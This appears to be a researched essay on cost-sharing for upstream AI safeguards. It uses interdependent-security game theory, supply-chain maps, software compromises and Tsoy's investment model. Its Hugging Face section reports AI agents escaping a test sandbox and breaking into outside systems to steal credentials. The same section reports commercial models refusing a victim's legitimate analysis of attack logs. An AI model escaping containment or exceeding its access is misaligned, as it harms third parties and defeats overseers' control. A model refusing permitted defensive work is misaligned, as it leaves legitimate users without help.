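# Whether AI deployers can be induced to share the cost of model providers' safeguards

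## Why one firm's security depends on what other firms spend

A small number of firms train large general-purpose AI models, and thousands of others rent or download those models, adapt them and build products on them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats this supply chain as a network of organisations, in which one is upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work. A provider is a firm that trains a general-purpose model and supplies it to others, and a deployer is any firm downstream of the provider.

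An app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits is a typical case. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which one organisation trains a large language model and the app's developer trains it further, or fine-tunes it, on data from two hospitals. A separate company can also do the fine-tuning, adapting the model to medical language and selling it to several app developers. Suppose the original model tends to invent a plausible dose when the recording is unclear. The wrong dose then appears in a clinic's notes under the app developer's brand, even though the fault began with the model's provider. The fine-tuner can try to train the model not to do this, and the app developer can add a check, but both may fall short because, as Hopkins and colleagues point out, firms downstream cannot always reverse what a firm upstream has done.

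Upstream safeguards are protective measures that a provider pays for and carries out, such as safety training, data filtering or testing. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of competing travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes offer customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each agency can train a safer model on its own private data, which helps only that agency, or pay the provider for additional safety training, which helps all of them. The upstream safeguard can cost the group less, because one firm does once what every deployer would otherwise do for itself. It is much less obvious who should pay. The provider bears the cost, its customers get part of the benefit, and each customer has some reason to wait for the others to pay. Whether deployers can be induced to contribute, and on what terms, is an open question.

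### The airline-baggage game

The standard model of this problem comes from airline security. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, asked whether firms have enough reason to protect themselves against a risk that depends partly on what other firms do. Their main example is checked luggage. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it usually has no time to screen bags transferred from another airline's flight, so a careless airline can let a bomb onto a careful airline's plane. This happened in December 1988, when Pan Am flight 103 exploded over Lockerbie. The bomb was in a bag that started in Malta, changed planes at Frankfurt and was loaded onto flight 103 at Heathrow. Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in a later paper with the same main title, recall that nobody inspected the bag at Frankfurt or London because people at each airport assumed it had been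 inspected at the start.

The simplest version of the model has two identical airlines, each of which either pays for screening or does not. An airline that does not screen runs a chance *p* of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane, and a chance *q* of loading one that explodes on the other airline's plane. A lost plane costs *L*, and screening costs *c* per trip. Screening removes all danger from an airline's own bags and does nothing about transferred ones. One further assumption does a lot of work: two bombs on a plane are no worse than one. Kunreuther and Heal put in *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.1, *L* = 1000 and *c* = 185, which keeps the arithmetic easy and has nothing to do with real flights. The expected costs are then:

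| | Airline B screens | Airline B does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Airline A screens** | A bears 185, B bears 185 | A bears 285, B bears 200 |
| **Airline A does not screen** | A bears 200, B bears 285 | A bears 280, B bears 280 |

If B screens, A faces danger only from its own bags, which cause an expected loss of 0.2 × 1000 = 200. Screening removes that loss and costs 185, so A screens. If B does not screen, some of the planes A would protect from its own bags would still be lost to a bag from B. This overlap is worth 0.2 × 0.1 × 1000 = 20, so screening reduces A's expected loss by only 180, which is less than the 185 it costs. A therefore does not screen, and B, reasoning the same way, does not either.

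So the game has two Nash equilibria, that is, two outcomes from which neither airline gains by changing its own choice alone. Either both screen and bear 185 each, or neither does and they bear 280 each. Nothing in the game itself selects the better one. Both equilibria exist whenever the cost of screening lies between *pL*(1 − *q*) and *pL*, here between 180 and 200. (The draft of December 2002 that circulates online has the two bounds the wrong way round in one place and gives them correctly a few pages later.)

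If screening costs less than 180, each airline screens whatever the other does. Above 200, neither will, although at any cost up to 280 both would be better off if both did. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best move leaves everyone worse off. Anyone designing a scheme needs to know which range applies. Between 180 and 200, a believable promise is enough, because an airline that is sure its partner will screen will do so out of self-interest. Without that trust, a subsidy of slightly more than 5 per airline would bring a cost of 185 below 180, where both screen. Between 200 and 280, each airline gains by breaking a promise to screen, so someone has to change the payoffs, with money or by compulsion.

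Researchers have since applied the model well beyond airports. *A Survey of Interdependent Information Security Games* (Laszka, Felegyhazi and Buttyan, 2014) defines an interdependent security game as any model in which several selfish but non-malicious players decide whether to invest in security and each player's risk depends on the others' investments. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the model to AI, with a theorem about underinvestment based on the mechanism that Kunreuther and Heal identified.

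### Tipping

If firms are stuck in the bad equilibrium only because each expects the others to do nothing, persuading some of them may be enough. Heal and Kunreuther work through a case with three airlines that differ in what screening costs them and in the risk they pose to each other. Screening costs 85 each for airlines 1 and 2, and 200 for airline 3. Airline 3 also poses the greatest risk to the others. If it does not screen, its bags have a 0.3 chance of destroying a plane of airline 1 and the same chance of destroying one of airline 2's, compared with 0.1 for bags from airline 1 or 2. When nobody screens, the three airlines bear expected losses of 433, 433 and 352. In that situation, airlines 1 and 2 would screen only if it cost them less than 63, so they don't.

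If airline 3 starts screening, the value of screening to each of the other two rises from 63 to 90. That exceeds their cost of 85, so both start screening too, which economists call tipping. The three airlines' bills fall to 85, 85 and 200. Airline 3 will not go first unprompted, because acting alone it would spend 200 for a benefit of 162. A payment of 38 would close that gap, and airlines 1 and 2 each stand to gain 348. Heal and Kunreuther remark that the two could profitably pay airline 3 to switch, which is roughly the arrangement a deployer would need to reach with a provider.

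The minimum critical coalition is the smallest group of firms whose investment leads all the others to invest. Under some symmetry assumptions, it consists of the firms that put the most risk on others, and Heal and Kunreuther prove that it is also the cheapest group to win over. The other firms may follow in stages, which they call a cascade. If airline 2's cost is 95 instead of 85, for example, airline 3's switch makes screening worthwhile only for airline 1, whose switch then makes it worthwhile for airline 2. A firm's influence on the others depends partly on how much risk it stops passing to them and partly on how close they already are to investing. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther 2003) develops this point for firms of different kinds.

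But tipping can occur only when one firm's precautions make the next firm's precautions more worthwhile. Vaccination, by contrast, reduces other people's risk of infection, and so gives them less reason to get vaccinated. Research spending behaves similarly when firms can learn from each other's discoveries. In these cases Heal and Kunreuther find a single equilibrium, often with too little investment, and no small group can lead the rest to invest.

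### Where the AI chain differs from the airlines

Airlines transfer bags to each other, so risk runs in both directions, but in the AI chain it runs mainly from the model provider down to deployers. An app developer that skimps on checks endangers its own users but does not make the provider's model or a rival's app worse. Cen and colleagues note, however, that user data often flows back to improve upstream models, and Hopkins and colleagues mention articles written by a language model that end up in the training data for its next version. These loops look like a secondary channel for most of the failures a deployer worries about.

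When risk passes only from provider to deployer, the deployer cannot induce the provider to invest by taking precautions itself, but it may be able to do so by paying. Suppose firm A in the two-airline example is now a provider and firm B a deployer, with risk passing only from A to B. Suppose also that a failure costs the provider half as much as before, so that going without the safeguard costs it 100 in expectation instead of 200. (These changes are an illustration and not Kunreuther and Heal's.) The provider will not spend 185 to save 100, and the deployer's precautions cannot change that because they don't make the provider any safer. But if the provider invests, the deployer's expected cost falls from 280 to 185, a gain of 95, while the provider loses only 85. A payment of 90 from the deployer would leave both slightly better off.

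A flaw in a model can also harm every deployer that inherits it, whereas a bomb explodes once, on one plane. Kunreuther and Heal contrast the bomb with a computer virus, which can damage every machine on a network without wearing out, and they call the virus a public bad and the bomb a private one. With ten firms, the same *p*, *q* and *L*, and nobody else protected, their formulas make protection worth about 181 to an airline but only about 77 to a computer owner, and the second figure approaches zero as the network grows. An inherited model flaw resembles the virus in that it reaches the tenth deployer undiminished. Laszka and colleagues make the same observation about dominant software suppliers, where a single flaw in one product exposes many users together. But each additional unprotected machine on a network is a new source of infection, while an additional deployer is mostly one more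 recipient of the flaw. Growth in the number of deployers therefore need not weaken anyone's reason to protect itself, and it raises the total value of fixing the flaw at its source.

The two-airline example also assumes that a plane can only be lost once. This assumption creates the overlap of 20, and without it the second equilibrium disappears. Heal and Kunreuther show that tipping requires losses to be at least partly non-additive in this way. The assumption fits a catastrophe, or a failure that bankrupts the firm. It fits the travel agencies badly, because a chatbot that gives bad legal advice can do it again, and the agency pays each time. Tsoy's model leaves catastrophic risks aside, so its accidents grow in proportion to use. For such everyday failures, a deployer's reason to fix the faults it introduces itself hardly depends on what the provider does, and a scheme that relies on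 tipping would probably disappoint.

The firms are also very unequal. Among 3,677 companies with established ties to other companies, Cen and colleagues find that the top tenth hold about 80% of the ties. Among the 1,204 companies linked through models, the top tenth hold about 85%. The data come from public documents, and the search started from 36 model providers, so coverage is most complete around those providers. The figures count ties, and Cen and colleagues expect that weighting them by revenue would show more concentration. Either way, there is little doubt that the provider has the most leverage in most chains, followed at some distance by a few very large customers. A small app developer cannot make much difference on its own by paying or refusing to pay.

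Finally, Kunreuther and Heal suggest that airlines that screen bags could refuse transfers from airlines that don't, or that the industry association could make screening a condition of doing business. The equivalent for a deployer is to drop the provider's model, but that is often expensive. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention (2025)* describes how developers who build an application around one model's quirks find it costly to switch. Developers also tend to see little of what happens upstream, so a deployer may not know that its provider has cut back on testing until something goes wrong.

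### Free-riding, and the case for sharing the bill

It is easy to picture a single deployer paying the provider for a safeguard. If ten deployers use the same model and each has the same 95 to gain, the safeguard is worth 950 to them together, far more than the 85 the provider is short. But each deployer gets its 95 whether or not it contributes, as long as the provider goes ahead. Each would therefore prefer to free-ride, meaning to benefit from the safeguard while the other nine pay for it.

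The baggage game in its two-equilibrium range does not have this problem. An airline that skips screening while its partner screens bears 200 where it could have borne 185, so it gains nothing by shirking. Its difficulty is one of confidence. With an upstream safeguard the difficulty is the opposite one, since the more certain a deployer is that others will pay, the less reason it has to join them. That puts the AI case closer to research spending than to luggage. (A provider could in principle keep its safer model for those who contribute, which would restore some of the incentive, at the price of leaving the rest exposed.)

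How bad free-riding gets depends on how contributions combine. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian treats a system's reliability as a public good that can depend on everyone's total effort, the weakest effort or the best effort. A safeguard that needs pooled money from many deployers is a total-effort case. If one very large deployer could fund it alone, the situation is nearer to the best-effort case, in which, in theory, the firm with the most at stake pays and the others contribute nothing. That outcome seems quite possible for some safeguards because the firms are so unequal. The safeguard would be funded, but the large deployer would be subsidising its smaller competitors and might well object.

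Firms can instead agree explicitly to share the cost. *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks (2022)* separates a firm's intrinsic risk, which arises from its own operations, from its extrinsic risk, which partners pass to it. A firm can guard its own links to its partners, or the partners can jointly pay to remove the risk at its source. In the case of the medical app, every developer could buy or build its own check for invented doses, or the developers could together pay the provider to train the model to stop inventing them. If the provider's fix works for all of them and costs less than the separate checks it replaces, there is a saving to divide.

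Firms disagree about how to divide the cost of shared safeguards. An equal split is simple but hard on small firms. A split by usage charges a harmless high-volume product more than a risky niche one. The Shapley value, which charges each firm the average cost it adds to the group, is meant to match each firm's share to how much of the cost it causes. Under any of these rules, a deployer will compare its share with what it would spend on protecting itself and with what it would pay if it stayed out while the others continued, which may be nothing.

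## Establishing which risks pass down the chain and who bears the loss

A deployer can judge its share of a safeguard's cost only if it has some idea of what it would lose without the safeguard. The designer of a cost-sharing scheme therefore starts by drawing the chain. For each link between two firms, the designer records which risks can pass along it, in which direction, and how much each firm would lose.

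Hopkins and colleagues draw the chain as a directed graph, in which each point is a model or dataset and an arrow runs from a component to whatever somebody builds with it. For the medical app, arrows run from the original language model and each hospital's data to the app's model. The loss to write beside each arrow is the firm's expected penalty, which is what the firm itself expects to lose if nobody secures it against the fault. Suppose an invented dose has a 1% chance each year of costing the app developer $500,000 in a settlement. The expected penalty is then $5,000 a year, which counts harm to the patient only to the extent that the developer pays for it.

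Filling in the chart is difficult because firms at the end of the chain often don't know which risks they have inherited. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons. Suppliers don't disclose the risks they know about, most likely to protect commercial confidentiality. Sometimes they don't know they have created a risk. Some risks arise only when components from different firms interact. A questionnaire to suppliers can help with the risks they know about, but risks from interactions between components may show up only in tests of the finished product.

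Second-hand information also becomes less accurate as it passes down the chain. Hopkins and colleagues studied chains in which each firm explains its model's decisions by combining its own analysis with its suppliers' explanations. They prove that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the chain, and in their simulations the combined explanations became less accurate as chains grew longer and wider. The simulated models were tiny, and explanations of single decisions are a special kind of information. Still, it seems safer to ask every firm about its direct suppliers and combine the answers than to ask the last firm about the whole chain.

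### The shape of the network

Mapping the real chain completely would require access to private contracts. In a study published in November 2026, Cen and colleagues instead used a program to search Google for partnerships, investments and similar deals involving each of the 36 starting providers, month by month from November 2022. A language model then extracted the relationships from each page. The dataset covers more than 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 excluding those that appear fewer than three times.

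They checked 50 entries by hand. Every field was right in 45, one had the wrong status, and they could not check the sources of the other four. The entries look fairly reliable, but omissions are harder to judge. About 80% of the relationships, counted month by month, appear in only one document each, which suggests that many others appear in none.

Ties among the 1,204 companies linked through models are as concentrated as they would be among about 28 companies with equal numbers of ties. For the 740 companies linked through chips and computing, the equivalent number is about 18. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but this trend is much less well established than the unevenness itself. The share of ties held by the top tenth of companies trends upward, but so does the equivalent number, which normally indicates falling concentration. Growth in the total number of companies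 may explain the discrepancy.

Around any one provider, the network looks like a hub with spokes. OpenAI, for example, has 311 supply ties, and 852 organisations lie within two steps downstream of it. But the hubs overlap. When an algorithm sorts the organisations into clusters, about 55% of the ties run between clusters. Some spokes also pass through a reseller. One entry lists ByteDance as using OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service. Money often flows in the opposite direction to models. For example, Salesforce's venture arm has invested in Anthropic, and a Salesforce partnership lets its customers use Anthropic's model Claude with their Salesforce data. For these reasons, Cen and colleagues call the structure a network rather than a chain or a tree.

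The shape of the supply chain affects whether a group of paying firms would hold together. If one provider supplies all the deployers, those that leave the group cannot run the safeguard themselves, because only the provider can carry it out. A deployer that already buys from two providers can move its business from one to the other. A reseller can contribute on behalf of customers the provider has never dealt with, or refuse and leave them all outside the scheme. A customer that owns part of its provider may recover some of its contribution through its shares, so it has a little more reason to pay than its competitors.

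### Four kinds of transfer

Compromised software passes down the chain when an attacker alters a component that other firms install. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, could carry a hidden change in the same way. A firm's exposure depends on how it connects to its supplier. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 software packages, including one from the French provider Mistral AI. LiteLLM (2026), which makes a widely used gateway connecting developers to many providers' models, reported that it was unaffected because its gateway sends requests straight to Mistral's servers and never loads that package. Two firms that buy the same model can therefore face different risks, so the chart has to show the technical connection as well as the contract.

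Products can inherit unsafe behaviour, such as the invented dose, from what the model learned in training. This behaviour is harder to trace than a bad software package. Hopkins and colleagues compare the mixture of contributions in a fine-tuned model to a blended soup, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* likewise describes chains whose parts firms cannot easily separate to find and isolate a failure.

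A provider's attempt to make its model behave well can also leave deployers worse off. Hopkins and colleagues trained image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds while treating pictures with land and water backgrounds equally, as a stand-in for fairness between groups of people. They then fine-tuned each classifier towards its own fairness goal, training more than 10,000 models in total. The fine-tuned models did not reliably inherit the original constraint. But the more strongly the original model had enforced it, the worse the combinations of accuracy and fairness that the fine-tuned models could reach, and the upstream choice of fairness rule mattered more than the downstream one. Because the fine-tuning changed only the last layer of a small model, the experiment may overstate how much an upstream choice limits a firm that can retrain more. A designer should still allow in the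 chart for deployers that a safeguard makes worse off.

Model changes are a different kind of problem because they can harm a deployer even when nothing is wrong with the new model. A product built around the old model's behaviour may break or cost more to run. Hopkins and colleagues point out that teams within one company can sort this out between themselves, but when the provider is a separate company, the deployer may learn of the change from its customers.

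Harm can also pass back up the chain. If a deployer misuses a model, or lets its customers do so, the provider may lose business, face legal claims or have to restrict a product that other deployers rely on.

### Two compromises of LiteLLM

On March 24, 2026, two malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for about 40 minutes on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers install software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* attributes the compromise to Trivy, a scanner the company used to check its own code for security problems. According to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), attackers had first compromised Trivy, which belongs to Aqua Security, and LiteLLM's release system installed the bad version automatically. The malicious code exposed cloud keys, access tokens and keys to AI providers' services.

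The security company CloudSEK reconstructed who was exposed and estimated 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 automated software pipelines, but it says the figures need independent verification. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, says only that the releases "may have exposed" credentials on this scale, and exposed firms did not necessarily lose anything.

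Mercor, which supplies AI companies with people who create and check training data, suffered losses after attackers reached it through LiteLLM. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* reports that Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI continued its projects and investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data. A hacking group claimed to have taken more than four terabytes of data, which Mercor had not confirmed. SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits* counts at least four class actions, with claims that include negligence and breach of an implied contract. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) puts the number at seven or more and lists biometric data and screenshots among the exposed material. The harm to those workers adds to Mercor's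 expected penalty only to the extent that the lawsuits make Mercor pay for it.

*Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor lost Meta as a customer because of the breach, but was nevertheless in talks by July to double its valuation to $20 billion. Losing a customer of that size must have been expensive, though it evidently did not deter investors.

LiteLLM could probably have stopped the March attack cheaply by fixing in advance which version of the scanner it used. Firms that ran the official Docker image, a ready-made installation of the gateway, escaped because the image fixes the version of each component in this way. Few of the firms harmed could have insisted on this precaution. LiteLLM is open source, so many of its users probably had no contract with the company beyond a licence. Meta could put pressure on Mercor by pausing work, but Mercor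 did not control LiteLLM's release system. Meta is itself a model provider, but here it was downstream because it was buying data.

A second attack followed on October 21, when LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published a version containing malware that stole login details. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that in May the company had accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. It noticed and removed the file, but did not revoke the key. An attacker used the key in October to gain control of LiteLLM's code. The malicious version stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. That figure probably overstates the number of victims, since one firm's automated systems may download the same package many times.

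Revoking the key in May would have closed this route at almost no cost. But LiteLLM had already tightened its security after the March attack, and that did not prevent the October attack. A designer should expect a software safeguard, and probably a model safeguard too, to remove only part of the risk, unlike screening in the baggage game.

Contracts made more difference the second time. Customers running LiteLLM's private enterprise release were unaffected, while users of the public version were exposed. The result resembles a supplier reserving its safer product for paying customers, whether or not anyone intended it.

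### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself.) According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing system. The agents then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

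The intruding agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, and it published no estimate of the cost. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets. If the agents had altered a popular model, the damage could have spread to every firm that downloaded it. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents also accessed four other public services.

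OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the test would show what its models could really do. In its technical report, OpenAI states that the guardrails it uses in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, the missing safeguard already existed, but using it would have made the test less informative. That is OpenAI's judgement with hindsight, though, and detection helps only if somebody acts on it in time. Better isolation of the test environment would have addressed the problem more directly. Hugging Face could also have closed the two weaknesses earlier, so a safeguard at either company might have been enough.

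A test at OpenAI led to the attack that harmed Hugging Face, which would have been just as exposed if it had never bought anything from OpenAI. This is a problem for a scheme financed by deployers, because OpenAI's customers would have had little reason to pay for safer testing to prevent a loss that fell on someone else. A rule that divides costs among customers would also leave out that loss. Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it when it published its account on July 16. OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement on July 21 (Fortune, 2026).

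One of Hugging Face's difficulties did come from products it was trying to use. When its staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with openly available weights, and ran it on its own machines. The safeguards may well protect other people, but they hindered a legitimate user while it was dealing with an attack.

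### A change that doubled the bill

The losses from a model change can be easier to price. Between July 4 and July 10, 2026, bills rose sharply for some teams that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, through LiteLLM and Amazon's cloud. Anthropic's models can store work they have done on the earlier part of a conversation and reuse it cheaply. LiteLLM had changed how its gateway arranged the instructions sent to the model, which stopped much of this reuse. For the customers who reported the problem, the share of requests that could draw on stored work fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending rose to two or three times its usual level. A team that normally spent $1,000 a day would have paid an extra $1,000 to $2,000 for each day the fault lasted. The answers were still correct, so only the bill and the reuse rate revealed the fault.

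LiteLLM traces the trigger to "a poorly documented change" in how new Claude models and Claude Code handled instructions. Clearer documentation from Anthropic might have prevented the loss at very little cost. But LiteLLM took full responsibility, reasoning that customers use a gateway to avoid having to keep track of every provider's quirks, and it has since added tests that would have caught the error. A similar but shorter failure occurred in February, when Claude Code began sending settings that other companies' cloud services did not recognise. LiteLLM passed them on, and requests failed for about three hours.

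The teams affected in July used Anthropic's tool, bought access to the model from Amazon and relied on LiteLLM to connect the two. A team that had a contract with one of these firms would not necessarily have had a claim against the firm that made the mistake. It is also unclear how a designer should divide the loss between Anthropic and LiteLLM, since either could have easily avoided it. I am inclined to treat such cases as a reason for better notice of changes, which costs too little to need a fund.

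### Filling in the table

Clear cases of a deployer's misuse damaging its provider are much harder to find. The October attack on LiteLLM suggests one way this could happen. Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the malware's upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they gave access to. Someone who gets in this way can misuse a model in a deployer's name and leave the provider to deal with the consequences. The cost to providers is unknown.

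A cost-sharing scheme is mainly meant for cases in which a deployer loses money because the model it bought behaves unsafely, and none of these incidents quite fits that description. This may partly reflect what companies publish. A company usually has to warn its users after a break-in, but a travel agency whose chatbot gives bad advice can quietly refund the customer. The scheme's designer would have to ask deployers for their records of refunds, complaints, settlements and staff time. However, a deployer that expects its share of the cost to rise with its reported losses has a reason to understate them.

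The table below applies the method to the incidents above and adds the two links with the weakest evidence. The last column rates confidence in the size of the loss, because the causes are mostly well established.

| Link | Risk | Loser | Size of loss | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy to LiteLLM to its users, March 2026 | Compromised software | Firms that installed the bad versions, including Mercor | Perhaps 2,500 organisations exposed; Mercor lost work from Meta and faces at least seven lawsuits | Low for the total, moderate for Mercor |
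| Mercor to AI companies, March 2026 | Stolen training data | Meta, possibly OpenAI | Unknown | Low |
| LiteLLM to its users, October 2026 | Compromised software | Users of the public version | About 49,000 downloads; cost unknown | Low |
| OpenAI's test environment to Hugging Face, July 2026 | Unsafe model behaviour, outside any supply contract | Hugging Face and other services | Rebuilt machines, new credentials, an investigation; no published cost | Low |
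| Anthropic to LiteLLM to Claude Code users, July 2026 | Poorly documented model change | Teams paying for usage | Two to three times normal daily spending, for up to a week | High for teams that reported it |
| Provider to deployer | Unsafe behaviour in a purchased model | Deployer | Deployer's own records needed | Low |
| Deployer to provider | Misuse, or use of stolen access | Provider | Unknown | Very low |

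## Predicting what providers will spend if no scheme exists

Providers already spend money on safety, and deployers pay for part of it through their access fees. A safer model causes its users fewer losses, so the provider can charge more for it. Only safeguards that providers would not have funded anyway count as benefits of a cost-sharing scheme. Scheme designers who overlook this may ask deployers to pay twice for the same safety training, once in the fee and again in their contribution.

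Once a scheme is running, nobody can observe what the provider would have spent without it, so the designer has to predict it. The model that Tsoy illustrates with competing travel agencies is a good place to start.

### From the provider's investment to the deployer's profit

In Tsoy's model, one provider serves several deployers that compete with each other. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety. It then bargains with each deployer separately over an access fee. Next, each deployer decides how much extra safety training to do on its own data. Finally, the deployers choose how much to produce and sell. At every step, each firm maximises its own profit, taking earlier decisions as given and anticipating later ones. The two kinds of firm have these profits:

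Provider's profit = access fees − cost of running the model − provider's safety spending

Deployer's profit = sales − production costs − accident costs − access fee − deployer's safety spending

Accident costs appear only in the deployer's equation. Tsoy assumes that the provider is not liable, and loses no reputation, when, for example, a travel agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice. The provider's only reason to invest is that a safer model brings in higher fees.

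Safety training makes accidents rarer. Production and accidents together cost a deployer this much per unit of output:

*c* = *a* + *b* / *E*^β

Here *E* is the amount of safety training data that is effective for the deployer's product. *a* covers the costs of production and of accidents that no amount of data would prevent. The size of the avoidable accident cost depends on *b*, and β measures how quickly data reduces that cost. If β is 0.5, a deployer has to quadruple *E* to halve the avoidable cost.

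Both firms contribute to the effective data:

*E* = *k* + *N*^ρ

The amount of data the deployer contributes is *k*. The amount the provider contributes is *N*, which counts the model's initial safety as one unit. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's data transfers to the deployer's task. If ρ is 0.5, 100 units of the provider's data help a travel agency as much as 10 units of its own. This is inefficient for a single agency but worthwhile if enough agencies benefit.

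A deployer keeps adding data until another unit would cost more than it saves. In Tsoy's model, this happens at the same value of *E* whatever the provider has done. That value is (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where λ is the price of a unit of the deployer's data and *A* measures how strongly the deployer's profit depends on its costs. The deployer adds enough data to raise *E* to that value, or none if the provider has already reached it.

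While deployers still add their own safeguard spending to the provider's, more spending by the provider saves the deployers money but makes no product safer. A modest cost-sharing scheme could therefore succeed financially without lowering the accident rate.

### Why the provider stops at a quarter of the optimum

The access fee divides the gain from using the model. Tsoy uses a standard method called Nash-in-Nash bargaining, in which each pair of firms settles its own fee while taking all the other deals as given. The fee maximises

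(deployer's gain)^(1 − φ) × (provider's gain)^φ

where each firm compares the deal with what it would earn if that deployer went without the model. The number φ is the provider's bargaining power. With a flat subscription fee, the provider ends up with a fraction φ of the joint gain. If φ is 0.5 and safety training saves a deployer $1 million, the fee rises by $500,000.

Suppose ten deployers each aim for 8 units of effective data, a unit costs $1 million whoever buys it, and φ and ρ are both 0.5. (These numbers are illustrative, not Tsoy's.) The table compares three levels of investment by the provider, with amounts of money in millions of dollars.

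| | No investment | Provider's own choice | Industry optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's data, including the starting unit | 1 | 6.25 | 25 |
| Provider's spending | 0 | 5.25 | 24 |
| Each deployer's spending | 7 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Spending by all eleven firms | 70 | 60.25 | 54 |
| Extra fees the provider collects | 0 | 7.5 | 20 |
| Effective data behind each product | 8 | 8 | 8 |

When the provider has 6.25 units, one more would save each deployer about $200,000, or $2 million across all ten. The provider would collect half of that in fees, which just covers the $1 million the unit costs, so it stops there. The eleven firms together would do best if it continued to 25 units, where one more would save the deployers just the $1 million it costs.

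In general, the provider chooses *N* = (φ*m*ρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ)), where *m* is the number of deployers and λₚ is the price of the provider's data. The industry optimum is the same expression without φ. The provider therefore invests φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the optimum, here 0.5², or a quarter. That quarter includes the unit the model starts with, so the provider's new spending is $5.25 million out of a possible $24 million, or about 22%.

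A quarter of the investment still achieves most of the saving, because the first units of data save the most. The provider's own choice cuts total spending by $9.75 million, out of a possible $16 million. A scheme could save at most the remaining $6.25 million, before its running costs.

The deployers would pay for this improvement if they could act together. Moving from 6.25 to 25 units would leave the provider $6.25 million worse off and the deployers $12.5 million better off after paying their higher fees, so a joint payment of $9 million from the deployers to the provider would benefit everyone. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem and notes that fee bargaining does not produce the payment.

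This is because the provider has already spent its money by the time the firms discuss fees. A deployer then pays according to what the model is worth to it and how well it can bargain, regardless of how much the training cost. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A deployer could avoid it by making an offer before the provider invests, but a deployer acting alone would count only its own savings. In the example, it would pay for an increase from 6.25 to about 7.6 units. The other nine would then free-ride, since none of them would find it worthwhile to add more. A scheme therefore has to overcome both hold-up and free-riding.

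The size of the shortfall depends heavily on two numbers that Tsoy does not estimate from data. If the provider's bargaining power is 0.8 instead of 0.5, it invests 64% of the optimum. If its bargaining power stays at 0.5 but transferability rises to 0.8, it invests only about 3%. The returns on data that transfers well diminish slowly, so halving the reward leads to a much larger cut in investment. (With data that good, however, the optimum would often be high enough to make the deployers' own training unnecessary, and the formula would no longer apply.)

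The provider's investment also depends on the form of the fee. Providers commonly charge by the token, a small piece of text. This raises the cost of every sale a deployer makes, so the deployer loses some business to its competitors. With ten deployers whose products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each dollar a deployer pays this way reduces its profit by about $1.23. The provider therefore gets less out of the same saving, and its investment falls from a quarter of the optimum to about a sixth.

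The formula also predicts that a provider with more customers will invest more, because each unit of data then replaces more of the deployers' work. The cost of accidents does not appear in the formula. While deployers are still topping up, a heavier penalty for accidents leads them to train more but does not change the provider's spending.

With enough customers, the provider does all the safety training itself. In the example, this would happen at 32 deployers if their target stayed at 8 units. Beyond that number, the provider's decision sets the safety of every product, so a scheme that raised the provider's spending would reduce accidents. The scheme's designer therefore needs to know whether deployers still do safety training of their own. If they do, the scheme should be judged mainly on the money it saves them.

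### When deployers spend too much

Tsoy also finds that competing deployers generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. A travel agency that has fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can attract more customers. The agency gains from this, but the industry gains less because those customers mostly come from other agencies. With ten deployers and the same moderate substitutability, cutting costs is worth four times as much to the deployer that does it as to the industry. If β is 0.5, each deployer would aim for about two and a half times as much safety data as would maximise the industry's profit.

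"Too much" here refers only to profit and leaves out harm to customers that no firm pays for. When Tsoy includes this harm, the best level of investment usually rises, provided that training can prevent most of the harm. Firms that choose their precautions jointly might therefore use the agreement to cut them. In Tsoy's model they would want to, and the public would bear part of the resulting harm. A cost-sharing agreement should probably set a minimum level of safety for the finished products as well as each firm's contribution.

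Competition can also reduce how much deployers invest. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a provider and two deployers that compete on price and quality. In the model, stronger price competition can reduce what a deployer earns from fine-tuning, which weakens its incentive to invest in quality. The paper studies quality in general, not safety, but Tsoy's model contains a similar effect. As the number of deployers grows, each one's profit shrinks, and so does its target for safety data.

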